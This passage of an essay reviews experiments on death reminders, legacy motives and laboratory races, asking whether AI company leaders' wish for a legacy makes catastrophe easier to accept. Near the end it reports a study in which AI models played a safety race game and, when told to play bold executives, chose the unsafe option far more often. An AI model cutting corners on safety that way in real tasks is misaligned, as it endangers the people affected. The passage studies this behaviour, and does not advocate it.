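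Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, then tried 45 combinations of exclusions and compared how well the data fitted the hypotheses of an effect and of no effect. With nearly all the participants, the data favoured no effect by a factor of about 10. With the exclusions Chatard and his colleagues preferred, the result was close to a tie, ranging from about 2 to 1 against an effect to 1.3 to 1 in favour. The strictest version of these exclusions kept only 225 people. Only two of the 45 combinations favoured an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7.

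The complaint about exclusions is therefore reasonable, but it doesn't show that the original finding was right, because the exclusions remove most of the participants and leave too few to test whether the effect exists. If the effect appears only among certain patriotic Americans, we can also infer little from it about AI developers, many of whom grew up in other countries.

Other objections concern the procedure. In their own account of the project, Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff report that at least one of the original authors would not have run it between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when American patriotism may have been unusually divisive. Treger and colleagues suggest that online participants, who sign up for small payments and want to finish quickly, may approach death too rationally or rush through the delay. But one of their five studies took place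 mostly in person and also failed, as did the Norwegian laboratory experiment. That experiment had no task intended purely as a delay, although participants spent about five minutes naming the colours of words before they read any essays.

These explanations may be correct, but each one limits the conditions under which the theory applies. If an election or a computer screen is enough to cancel the effect of thinking about death, that effect is unlikely to last through years of board meetings, product launches and lawsuits.

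The defenders' argument about statistical power is stronger. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size. The original experiments typically had about 28 people in each group, enough to detect a *d* of 0.75 about 79% of the time. If the true effect is half as large, the power drops to about 27%, so a replication of that size would usually miss a real effect. This helps explain some of the failures in the smaller studies, but not the failure of *Many Labs 4*, which was large enough to easily detect an effect half the size of the published average. The argument also casts doubt on the original experiments, because studies with so little power should have failed much more often than the published record suggests.

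### How large the effect might be

Recent reviews have tried to estimate what the published experiments would show without publication bias. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the terror of publication bias*, examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the method. Their methods often gave conflicting results. They concluded that some studies had probably detected real effects but many individual findings might be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to follow expert guidance strictly and to assume a correlation of 0.18, about half the 2010 average.

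*R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a Replication Index blog post about the review, argues that this is too generous. It estimates that about 11% of studies like these would reach significance if researchers reported every result, with a margin of error from 5% to 21%. Chance alone would produce 5%, so the post could not rule out that all the significant findings were false positives, though it did not show that they were.

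A later post, Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, traced much of the disagreement between methods to a coding error. Chen and colleagues had apparently entered one test statistic, *F*, as if it were another, *t*. In a comparison of two groups, *F* is the square of *t*, so the mistake would greatly exaggerate the strongest results. After correcting the error, the author estimated an average *d* of 0.12 with one method and 0.17 with another.

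The table gives the main estimates as the chance that someone who wrote about death shows more of the predicted response than someone who did not. If writing about death had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

| Source of the estimate | Effect size (*d*) | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis of 277 experiments, 2010 | 0.75 | 70% |
| Size that Chen and colleagues advise assuming | 0.37 | 60% |
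| Replication Index, after correcting for bias and coding | 0.12 to 0.17 | 53% to 55% |
| *Many Labs 4* | 0.07 | 52% |

The last two rows are compatible, since the confidence interval for *Many Labs 4* extends to 0.17. The most reasonable conclusion is that thinking about death has at most a small average effect on how people defend their worldviews, and perhaps none. An experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.12. In total, that is about as many people as all the laboratories in *Many Labs 4* tested.

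None of the replications described here repeated the driving or fame experiments, so they don't directly refute them. But those experiments come from the same tradition, and the driving result is especially fragile because it depends on a reminder of death affecting people who take pride in driving differently from people who don't. Detecting such a difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect on everyone, even when the two groups are the same size. The four driving studies averaged about 150 people each.

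*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) examined a similar idea, that people reminded of death follow whatever social norm is on their minds. If so, a death reminder might make a founder more careful in a company that prized safety and more reckless in one that prized speed. Across 64 results, the average effect was 0.34 standard deviations, but estimates corrected for publication bias ranged from −0.36 to 0.15. The team, which included Burke, who led the 2010 meta-analysis, called for larger experiments with plans registered in advance.

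The writing task makes people think about death, at least a little. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested about 3,400 students at 22 laboratories in 11 countries. The students completed a puzzle with six word fragments that could become words about death. Those who had written about death completed an average of 0.17 more fragments that way than those who had written about dental pain. So other replications can't have failed simply because participants ignored the task. They might have failed because the increase in thoughts of death was too small to change anyone's attitudes.

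Rife and colleagues also found that thoughts of death were more common immediately after the task than after a delay. This contradicts the usual reason for including a delay, which is that people at first suppress such thoughts, which then return later. *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a commentary on the result, describes that reason as an assumption that researchers added after their experiments had worked only with a delay. Rife and colleagues ran their study mainly during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many students may already have been thinking about death. That could have weakened the effect of the writing task, but it does not obviously explain why thoughts of death were less common after the delay.

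### From students to executives

The advantage of an experiment over studying executives directly is that researchers can choose at random who writes about death. A reliable difference between the groups must then come from the task, not from differences in character or circumstances. Such a difference would have shown that thinking about death can change how much people want fame or how fast they drive, but not that the change lasts until the next day.

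Executives usually have much longer to think than participants in these experiments. Training a large AI model takes months, and the decision to release it involves engineers, lawyers and directors, who are not all thinking about death at the same time. A brief surge of ambition might affect a remark in a meeting, but it would have to recur often, and in the same direction, to change a company's safety policy.

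AI leaders also encounter the subject of death differently, since many discuss extinction openly and estimate its probability. According to the theory, the symbolic defences work mainly when death is just outside a person's attention, and Treger and colleagues note that blatant or rational reminders can weaken the effect. A person consciously thinking about a danger may try to avoid it instead. Open debate about AI risk could therefore make a leader more careful even if the theory were entirely true.

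Age is another difference. About two-thirds of the participants in the 2010 meta-analysis were between 17 and 27, and in some studies of older adults the effects weakened or reversed. An executive in his fifties may have had decades to get used to the idea of dying, and may already have children or a successful company to live on through.

For the same reasons, the failed replications are only weak evidence against Harris. A founder may have wanted to change the world since he was a teenager, without any reminder of death. Random assignment spreads people with such ambitions evenly between the two groups, so researchers cannot learn how strong the ambitions are, or what those people would sacrifice, by comparing the groups. Serious illness or the death of a colleague is closer to what might change an executive's priorities, but researchers cannot assign these at random.

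Of these experiments, the first study by Treger and colleagues came closest to the subject of an AI catastrophe. They asked 47 people to write about all human life suddenly ending, expecting that this might provoke the same defences as writing about one's own death. On average, these people judged the anti-American essay and the arrested woman no differently from people who had written about dental pain. With groups this small, the study could have missed a moderate effect, and neither judgement concerned who caused the end of human life.

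A direct test would ask participants to imagine running one of two rival companies, then rate how bad a fatal accident would be if their own company caused it and if the other did. Harris's claim implies that some people would rate the accident as less bad if their own company caused it, and terror management theory suggests that writing about death might increase this difference among those who take pride in their inventions. If guilt and fear of blame are stronger than pride, most people would rate their own company's accident as worse.

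## Experiments on legacy and future generations

Most of the death-reminder experiments measured how people judged essays and strangers. A smaller group of studies measured what people give up for those who will live after them, which bears more directly on whether wanting a legacy makes catastrophe easier or harder to accept. Psychologists call this choice an intergenerational dilemma. People living now can keep something or pass it on, and later generations can't bargain with them or give them anything in return.

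Without encouragement, people favour themselves and those near them. *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2008 experiment by Kimberly Wade-Benzoni, a psychologist at Duke University's business school. She gave university staff $7 each and let them leave some of it for another participant, who would receive 50% more than they left. They left less for someone due to take part in six months than for someone taking part the same day, and less for a student at another university than for a colleague. *The Egoism and Altruism of Intergenerational Behavior* (Wade-Benzoni and Tost, 2009) suggests that the wish for a legacy could overcome this reluctance, because helping future generations is a way of living on through them.

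### Gifts after a reminder of death

Wade-Benzoni, Tost and colleagues (2012), in *It's only a matter of time*, predicted that thoughts of death would make people prefer helping the future to helping the present. The Association for Psychological Science's *Fear of Death Prompts Leaders to Look Towards the Future* describes their two experiments. In the first, 54 students read a news article and commented on its style. Some read about a person killed in an aircraft accident, and the others about a Russian mathematician who might have solved a million-dollar puzzle. All then entered a lottery for $1,000 and could promise part of any winnings to a charity that either met a community's immediate needs or made lasting improvements for the future. Students who read about the death promised an average of $236 to the future-oriented charity and $40 to the other, while those who read about the mathematician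 promised far more to immediate needs.

In the second experiment, 71 people imagined being vice president of an energy company that had discovered a cheap, efficient source of energy. They could keep it for the company's present use or give some away. Depending on the group, the recipient was another organisation now, another organisation in the future, or their own company in the future. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Reminders of Mortality Increase Concern for Environmental Legacy*, the researchers told everyone that the recipient would make better use of the energy than the company could now. People who had read about the death gave more to future recipients.

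The executive deciding what to do with a powerful new technology resembles the head of an AI company, except that the technology, an energy source, was safe and the only question was who would use it. The groups were also very small. The first experiment had four combinations of article and charity, with an average of 13 or 14 students in each. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is larger than even the most optimistic estimates of the usual effect of death reminders. Other death-reminder experiments have also replicated badly, so the $236 result is weak evidence.

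These experiments also leave open whether people were responding to death or just to something unpleasant. Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2018) tested this with two comparison groups in *The Impact of Mortality Salience on Intergenerational Altruism*. They asked 299 Americans to each write about one of three things: their own death, a visit to the dentist or a trip to buy groceries. The participants rated their mood, did a short puzzle and then said whether the needs of the current generation or of future generations should come first when the two conflict.

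| Writing task | Negative mood (1 to 5) | Put future generations first |
|---|---|---|
| Own death | 1.72 | 63.2% |
| Visit to the dentist | 1.78 | 51.5% |
| Buying groceries | 1.39 | 45.7% |

People who had written about death were significantly more likely to favour future generations than people who had written about groceries, but not significantly more likely than people who had written about the dentist. Writing about the dentist put people in as bad a mood as writing about death did, so some or all of the difference between the death and grocery groups could have come from feeling bad rather than from thinking about death. The 2012 experiments could not separate these explanations because their only comparison group read about a neutral topic, a clever mathematician.

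The study was too small to rule out an added effect of thinking about death. The gap between the death and dentist groups was about 12 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −2 to 25. Hu and his colleagues would have needed about 280 people in each group, nearly three times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size.

However, Hu and his colleagues also found that people who had written about death rated the UN's social goals, such as ending poverty and hunger, as less important than either of the other groups did. This effect appeared only among men, although the evidence for a difference between the sexes was borderline. The researchers suggest that Americans who had been thinking about death may have seen a global agenda as a threat to their own culture. If they are right, a reminder of death could make a leader more concerned about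 future generations in the abstract but less willing to support an international plan to protect them.

### Writing about how to be remembered

Researchers can also prompt the legacy motive without mentioning death. *How Will I Be Remembered?* (Zaval, Markowitz and Weber, 2015) began with a survey of 245 Americans, who could promise a tree-planting charity part of a $10 prize they might win in a lottery. The quarter of respondents with the strongest legacy motives promised an average of $3.41, compared with $1.75 for the quarter with the weakest.

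That difference might have reflected general kindness, so they then ran an experiment with 312 other people. A randomly chosen group spent about six and a half minutes writing about what they wanted future generations to remember them for, while the rest wrote nothing. Those who wrote promised the charity an average of $3.34, compared with $2.31 for the others, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. They also expressed somewhat more concern about climate change and stronger intentions to act on it over the following month.

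The essay instructions asked people to think of ways they would have a positive impact, which may have suggested that they ought to be generous. Promising money also cost them almost nothing. The survey had one lottery winner, and if the experiment did too, the extra dollar cost each writer about a third of a cent on average.

The comparison group's lack of a writing task was easier to fix. Wickersham, Zaval and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of place and legacy framing on climate action*, repeated the experiment with 988 Americans aged 18 to 87 and had the comparison group write about how to make scrambled eggs. Averaged across three age groups, people who wrote about their legacy promised $3.89 and those who wrote about eggs promised $3.35. The effect was about half its original size and was similar for young and old. The test was not fully independent, because Zaval worked on both studies.

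Wickersham and his colleagues asked a third group to write about a place they loved and how climate change might alter it. This group promised $3.99, so the legacy essay had no special advantage over an essay that made people think about what they might lose. The legacy essay did not make people think of death more readily in a word-completion test, which suggests that its influence doesn't depend on the disputed effects of death reminders.

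Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni (2025) provide stronger evidence from four preregistered studies with 3,656 participants. People who had reflected on how their lives would affect future generations allocated more of their wealth to charities and other collective causes, and less to their families. Norwegian students who wrote about death showed no such shift when they divided an imaginary lottery prize. Thinking about a legacy may therefore widen people's concern beyond their families in a way that thinking about death does not.

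But a prompt that changes how people divide hypothetical wealth may not lead them to do anything difficult, let alone delay a product while rivals catch up. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell et al., 2024) compared several ways of encouraging climate action among 59,440 people in 63 countries. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policies by 2.6%. But none of the methods increased the effort people put into a task that funded tree planting, and several reduced it.

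### Games in which the future can lose

Hurlstone and his colleagues ran an experiment that was closer to the problem of catastrophe and used real money. They put 180 people at an Australian university into groups of six. Each player had $40 to spend and another $45 at risk. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a shared climate account, and players kept whatever they had not paid in. If a group's payments reached $120, all its members kept their $45. If not, there was a 90% chance that they would all lose it.

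In ten groups, each player would receive the $45 in cash the next day if the group reached the target, and nine groups did. In another ten groups, the $45 would instead pay for trees, which would mainly help later generations by absorbing carbon, and only two groups reached the target. The last ten groups also played for trees but read three messages about legacy during the game, and seven reached the target. Players who saw the messages paid in about $4.70 more on average than those who played for trees without them.

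Ten groups per condition is a small sample. An exact test of seven successes against two gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is weaker evidence than the 0.03 that Hurlstone and his colleagues report from a different method. The messages also raised subjects other than legacy. One reminded players that they would die, another that future people are powerless, and a third that earlier generations had made sacrifices in the Second World War. All three told players that failing to act on climate change would have terrible consequences for later generations, and that they had a responsibility to prevent this. Some players may therefore have been responding to the moral argument rather than a wish to be remembered.

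*The Influence of Psychological Ownership of Nature and Legacy Motivation* (Zha, Li and Zhang, 2026) used a game that a selfish generation could end for all later generations. Each participant played with two simulated partners. Every player had 10 tokens, worth money, and decided how many to put into a shared forest. If the three players contributed at least 15 tokens in total, the next generation of players received resources and the game continued. If they contributed fewer, the game ended.

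In one experiment with this game, 180 people in China read a description of nature. For half of them, the text repeatedly called it "our" nature, to create psychological ownership, the feeling that something is yours whether or not you legally own it. That half contributed 6.74 tokens on average, compared with 6.30 for the rest. They also reported a stronger wish for an impact legacy, which statistically accounted for part of the difference in contributions.

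The readers felt that they owned the thing in danger, so we can't conclude that feeling like an owner makes people careful in general. An AI developer might feel that he owns humanity's future, but he might also feel that he owns the AI that endangers it. Zha and her colleagues note that a sense of personal, exclusive ownership can lead people to exploit nature instead of looking after it.

### Impact and reputation

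In a further experiment with the same game, Zha and her colleagues compared the two kinds of legacy. They assigned 230 people to three groups. One did a writing task designed to strengthen the wish for an impact legacy, another did a task designed to strengthen the wish for a reputation legacy, and the third was a comparison group. The impact group contributed 6.48 tokens, the reputation group 6.01 and the comparison group 5.67. Only the impact group gave significantly more than the comparison group.

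This doesn't establish that the wish for impact works better than the wish for reputation, because the researchers did not report testing one against the other. Their figures give a difference of 0.47 tokens between those two groups (95% confidence interval about −0.05 to 0.99). All three groups also gave more on average than 5 tokens, an equal share of the 15 needed, so three typical members of the comparison group would have kept the game going without any encouragement.

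Zha and her colleagues think the reputation task may have had little effect because the players were anonymous and later generations could not thank them. A survey that the psychologist Stylianos Syropoulos described to Vail (2022), in *Stylianos Syropoulos on legacy motivations*, supports this explanation. Syropoulos helped develop a questionnaire that measures the two motives separately. People who wanted an impact legacy reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, both visible and hidden, while people who wanted a reputation legacy reported more of the visible kind and less of the hidden kind. The survey found correlations between motives and behaviour, which do not show that one caused the other.

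If leaders of AI companies resemble these people, those who want to be remembered might put more into safety work that outsiders can see, such as published policies, than into internal security or tests that outsiders won't hear about. Outside inspection would then help even if it never caught anybody cheating, because it would make more of the hidden work visible.

Syropoulos's questionnaire also shows how narrowly psychologists have defined the wish for impact. All four of its statements about impact involve doing good, such as "It is important to me that my actions help future people." None measures whether a person wants the largest possible effect, good or bad, which is one of the unusual wishes that could make a catastrophe less frightening. Someone with that wish might agree with the statements anyway, or might score low and look like a person with no interest in legacy. The statements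 about reputation cover whether people want to be remembered, but not whether they want to be remembered well, so a person who would settle for infamy could get a high score.

### A safe gift or a great gamble

In these tasks, prompting people to think about their legacy mostly makes them more generous to later generations or has no clear effect. Harris's claim requires the opposite. The results fit the view that a catastrophe is worse for people who hold the common legacy motives. The evidence is better for the writing tasks than for reminders of death, and both have small effects.

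Participants in the experiments described here never have to choose between a modest, safe legacy and a great one that might destroy everything, as an AI leader does. Planting trees can't harm later generations, and the most selfish thing participants can do is keep some money. In the games where later generations can lose, a player who takes the risk gains a little more money but no glory. Caution, generosity and a good legacy therefore all require the same action, so researchers cannot tell which of them a participant cares about most.

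Suppose a leader who thinks of AI as a gift to humanity is deciding whether to launch a system. A successful launch would benefit later generations by 100, and a disaster would harm them by 900. Leaving aside the leader's own survival, launching also brings him a private benefit of 10. If the risk of disaster is 12%, the launch leaves later generations worse off by 20 on average (0.88 × 100 − 0.12 × 900 = −20). A leader who gives their interests a weight of *w* compared with his own will launch if 10 − 20*w* is positive, which means *w* is below 0.5. Prompting him to think about his legacy could raise *w* from 0.4 to 0.6, and he would then decide not to launch.

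If a developer puts the risk at 5%, he expects the launch to bring later generations an average benefit of 50, and the same legacy prompt makes him more willing to launch. Caring about later generations strengthens his commitment to whichever choice he already thinks is good for them. The experiments can't show how this concern affects an optimist, because participants could not misjudge whether they were helping.

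The tasks also lack a prize for being first. Many people can donate to a tree-planting charity, but only one company can be the first to build transformative AI. A leader who wanted credit for a good legacy would mind a safer rival's success more than a leader who wanted only to do good. In the race models, this would count as greater enmity, which could make the race more dangerous even if he dreaded every disaster equally.

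In follow-up experiments, Zaval and colleagues also found signs that thinking about legacy changes behaviour only when people feel they have some control over what happens. Hurlstone and colleagues similarly expect the effect to weaken when the benefit to later generations is uncertain, and they told their own players exactly how many trees the team would plant. An AI leader who is sure that a rival will build a dangerous system anyway may see no way to leave a good legacy by holding back.

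A few minutes of writing may also have little effect on a founder who has wanted a place in history for years. The 2015 survey is more relevant to such founders in one respect, because it compared people whose legacy motives already differed. It also found that people with stronger motives were more generous, but it measured only motives for leaving a positive legacy.

Researchers could study the missing choice by changing the game that Zha and her colleagues used. Each player could either leave the next generation a modest sum for certain or gamble on leaving a much larger one, with some chance of ending the game for everybody. Half of the players would have their names attached to the money if their gamble succeeded, and the other half would remain anonymous. If the first group gambled more often, the wish for a reputation would be making them more willing to risk the future.

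A leader can also satisfy the wish for a good legacy without changing the conduct that endangers it. The Association for Psychological Science tells the story of Alfred Nobel, who made a fortune from dynamite and weapons. In 1888 a newspaper confused him with his dead brother and printed a harsh obituary, which troubled him so much that he left his money to fund the Nobel prizes. The story may not be true, but in it Nobel improves his reputation by giving money away, not by making his inventions safer. The head of an AI company could fund hospitals while continuing to race, and by the measure used in the donation experiments, legacy would have made him generous.

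In six experiments, Wade-Benzoni, Sondak and Galinsky (*Leaving a legacy*) found that people thought more about their legacy, felt more guilt and responsibility, and were more generous when passing on a burden than when passing on a benefit. A leader who sees AI mainly as a benefit to pass on, such as a cure for disease, may therefore feel less responsibility than one who sees it as a danger that others will have to live with.

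## Laboratory races between people and between AI models

Unlike the legacy experiments, the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* gave players a rival to beat. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han recruited people online and paired them at random. Each player represented a company in a race for "technological supremacy", and in every round both players chose simultaneously between Safe and Unsafe development. The players were anonymous and competed for a few pounds, so winning could not bring them lasting fame.

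### The rules

A Safe choice moves a company forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by 1.5 steps. Each player immediately earns 1 point if both choose Safe and 2 points if both choose Unsafe. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. Whoever has gone further at the end wins 100 points, worth £2. Players who tie get 50 points each.

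At the end of the race, the winner may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in three of nine rounds has a 20% chance of a setback. If the players tie, both face this risk, but losers keep their points however often they chose Unsafe.

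The payments in each round are small compared with the prize, and a lead of half a step wins it, so a single Unsafe choice beats a rival who always chooses Safe. In a race of nine rounds, that one choice carries a setback risk of only 10%, even if the maximum risk is 90%. The table gives a player's average earnings in points for the two simplest policies.

| Player's policy and rival's policy | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
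|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe, rival always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Safe, rival always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

At a maximum of 60%, two careful players earn more than twice as much as two careless ones. But a player whose rival is always careless earns 27 points by being careless too, and only 5 by being careful. At 90%, a player can do better against a careless rival by choosing Safe once and then copying the rival. He stays half a step behind for the whole race and loses, but he faces no setback and collects about 17 points in round payments, more than the 7 he would expect from a tie.

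### Risk, rivals and falling behind

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rate was about 56% in both groups. They then added a third group with a maximum risk of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is hard to interpret because the third group played later and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. The difference was not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and appetite for risk.

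To measure appetite for risk, the experimenters had asked each player beforehand to pick one of six coin-toss gambles. The safest always paid 28 points, and the riskiest paid either 2 or 70. Players' choices did not predict how often they chose Unsafe in the race. This is weak evidence about pride or indifference to catastrophe, because a gamble for at most £1.40 doesn't measure how much someone would mind causing a disaster. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also chose it somewhat more often later, which may reflect lasting differences between people that the gambles did not measure.

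The best predictor of a player's choice in the main analysis was the rival's last move. If a player has just chosen Safe and would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, the estimated chance of choosing Unsafe rises to about 65% when the rival has just chosen Unsafe. In another analysis, which allowed for some pairs being more careless than others throughout, it rises only to 57%, and the effect narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057).

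The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each extra step of lead lowers the estimated chance of an Unsafe choice, for example from 50% to 43%. This effect is barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a round in which both chose Unsafe, the player in front is instead estimated to be more likely to choose Unsafe again. These results are hard to interpret partly because Unsafe choices create leads, so habitually careless players tend to be in front. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and much of the variation from round to round remains unexplained. Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much having one increased carelessness.

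Studies of other contests also give mixed results. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that professionals took greater risks when they were just behind the leaders. According to an earlier version, *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments*, these were weightlifters, who have to announce the weight they will attempt. Their attempts became more ambitious as their rank fell to about sixth place, then became safer again further down. Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, found that risk-taking in a two-person laboratory contest depended on the size of the lead and on whether the two players' gambles tended to succeed or fail together. *Leading-effect, risk-taking and sabotage in two-stage tournaments* found no evidence that professional teams made desperate gambles when they were behind.

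If AI companies behave like the weightlifters, the ones to worry about are those that are behind but still have a chance of winning, as in Stafford and colleagues' model of rival states.

### AI models in the same race

In August 2026 Han and Fernández Domingos, with a larger team, published a follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026), in which AI models played the game against copies of themselves. The paper compared seven models with the 340 people over the first five rounds. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 54% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

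Players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among people. Claude Opus 5 used only two of them, and 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. The models' narrower range is less surprising given that many runs of one model are more like one person playing repeatedly than like many different people playing.

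Some models also responded to risk much more than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of Unsafe choices fell from 100% to 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15% at every risk level. Claude Sonnet 5 was most like people in one respect, because its rival's last move was the best predictor of its next move. For GPT-5-nano, the gap between the two players was a much better predictor than the rival's last move.

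Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using the two small OpenAI models. With no instructions about its character, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, as would be expected if falling behind encourages risk-taking. When the researchers told it to act as an executive with a large appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. They suspect this was because the more careless copies had already taken the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's position made little difference to its choices.

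Seven models received such instructions, including two that were not in the main comparison. Telling a model to play the boldest character rather than the most cautious one raised its rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, the average rate stayed between 49% and 62% whichever gamble they had picked beforehand. A researcher could probably get an AI model to cut corners by telling it to play a founder who longs for a place in history, but the result would show how well the model follows instructions and very little about founders.

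It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is older and much smaller than most of the models in the races. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Newer models may do much better. Even so, the follow-up is better evidence about how AI models vary than about why human leaders take risks.

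### What corner-cutting reveals about motives

In the human experiment, people with no legacy at stake chose the dangerous option more than half the time, and they had good reason to if they expected their rivals to do the same. An AI company's skimping on safety in a close race is therefore weak evidence about its leader's feelings.

Suppose that, in a close race, 60% of ordinary leaders would cut corners, as would 80% of "proud" leaders, meaning those who take comfort in causing a disaster themselves. If an observer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular leader is proud, seeing him cut corners should raise that estimate only to 25%. Cutting corners while far ahead would be stronger evidence. If only 10% of ordinary leaders and 40% of proud ones would do so, the estimate should rise from 20% to 50%. The observer would still have to rule out other explanations, such as that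 the leader sincerely thinks the danger is small.

For the same reason, the experiment is only weak evidence against Harris. It shows that people will take risks without a special motive, but not that AI leaders lack one or that such a motive would add nothing to the pressure of competition. The game offered a £2 prize and no public recognition, so it couldn't bring out a wish for glory.

Recognition has influenced people's behavior even when lives were at stake. *Killer Incentives* (Ager, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 5,000 German fighter pilots in the Second World War. The armed forces' daily bulletin, which went out on the radio and in the press, occasionally praised a pilot by name. When it did, pilots who had once flown in his squadron shot down an average of 1.4 aircraft a month instead of 0.7, and their monthly death rate rose from 2.7% to more than 4.1%. They flew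 more missions and also ran a higher risk of death on each day of combat. The former comrades of equally successful pilots whom the bulletin had not mentioned showed no similar change.

So competition for standing can lead skilled people to accept a greater risk of dying, an effect that could easily fail to appear in a game played for small sums. But these pilots were reacting to the success of someone they knew. In a race model, their reaction resembles enmity more than comfort in a catastrophe. They also risked mainly their own lives, and could expect others to survive and remember their victories.

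### A race with a shared disaster

The biggest difference between the experiment and the race to build AI is that a setback in the experiment harms only a player who took the risk. In race models such as *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), every lab is exposed to the hazard that any lab creates. If a setback in the experiment harmed every player, deliberately staying behind, an odd way out of the risk, would no longer keep a player safe.

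Economists already have a laboratory game in which everyone can lose together. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* (2017) describes the original version, which has nearly the same rules as the climate game that Hurlstone and colleagues used. Only about half of the groups reached their target, even when missing it meant a 90% chance that players would lose the money they had left. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) simulates players who face different risks. If the average risk is 60%, for example, half of the players might face a risk of 80% and the rest a risk of 40%. This could represent leaders who have less to fear from a disaster no matter who causes it, but it doesn't cover leaders who mind a disaster less when they cause it themselves.

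To study that difference, experimenters could change the race game as follows. Both players would start with an extra 100 points, standing for what they would lose in a catastrophe, and a setback would wipe out the points of both. A coin toss would settle ties and award the whole prize, so that one player was always responsible for any disaster. The experimenters would then compare three versions:

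- Both players lose everything, whoever caused the disaster.
- Both players keep 20% of their points, whoever caused it.
- Only the player who caused it keeps 20%.

If the maximum risk is 60% and a rival always chooses Unsafe, a player earns more by always choosing Unsafe than by always choosing Safe. The average gain is about 25 points if both players lose everything, 33 if both keep a fifth, and 38 if only the one responsible keeps a fifth. Players who care about their earnings should therefore choose Unsafe most often when only the one responsible keeps something. This effect might be hard to detect, because people in the original game chose Unsafe equally often when the maximum risk rose from 60% to 90%, even though the increase cut the gain from matching a rival who chose Unsafe from 22 points to 1.

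Paying people to mind a disaster less would show how that motive affects a race, but not whether anyone has it. To test that, the experimenters could make both players lose everything in a disaster and offer recognition instead of money. They would publish the winner's name only if there was no disaster for half of the pairs, and in either case for the other half. More Unsafe choices in the second group would suggest that some people value credit even for a disaster, while fewer would suggest that fear of blame is stronger.

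## Executives, heads of government and the bomb scientists

Players in laboratory races risk a few pounds, while chief executives and heads of government take risks with companies and countries. Researchers can't assign these leaders a writing task about death, but they can study how executives act after a colleague dies. Company directors tend to be fairly old, and some die in office every year. If executives who lose a colleague then act differently from similar executives who don't, thoughts of their own deaths may be the reason.

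### After a death on the board

Two psychological theories make opposite predictions about bereaved executives. Terror management theory implies that they will pursue wealth and status harder, because business culture prizes both. Posttraumatic growth theory holds that people often rethink their priorities after a trauma, which implies that bereaved executives will care less about wealth and status. *Independent director death and CEO acquisitiveness* (Shi, Hoskisson and Zhang, 2017) tested the two predictions using acquisitions. Buying another company tends to raise a chief executive's pay and standing, and chief executives rarely leave the decision to others.

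Rice Business' *You Can't Take It With You* describes a study of 296 deaths of independent directors (board members from outside the management) between 2002 and 2012. The study excluded board chairs and directors who were also executives, because losing one of them could disrupt the business. After a death, chief executives made fewer acquisitions, especially large ones, and the drop was greater if the death was sudden. Chief executives who also sat on another company's board made fewer acquisitions at their own company after an independent director died at the other one, which suggests that the drop wasn't just due to boards being busy finding a replacement.

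This looks like a wish for a quieter life, which is evidence against glory-seeking. But grief could also reduce the number of deals without changing what the executives wanted.

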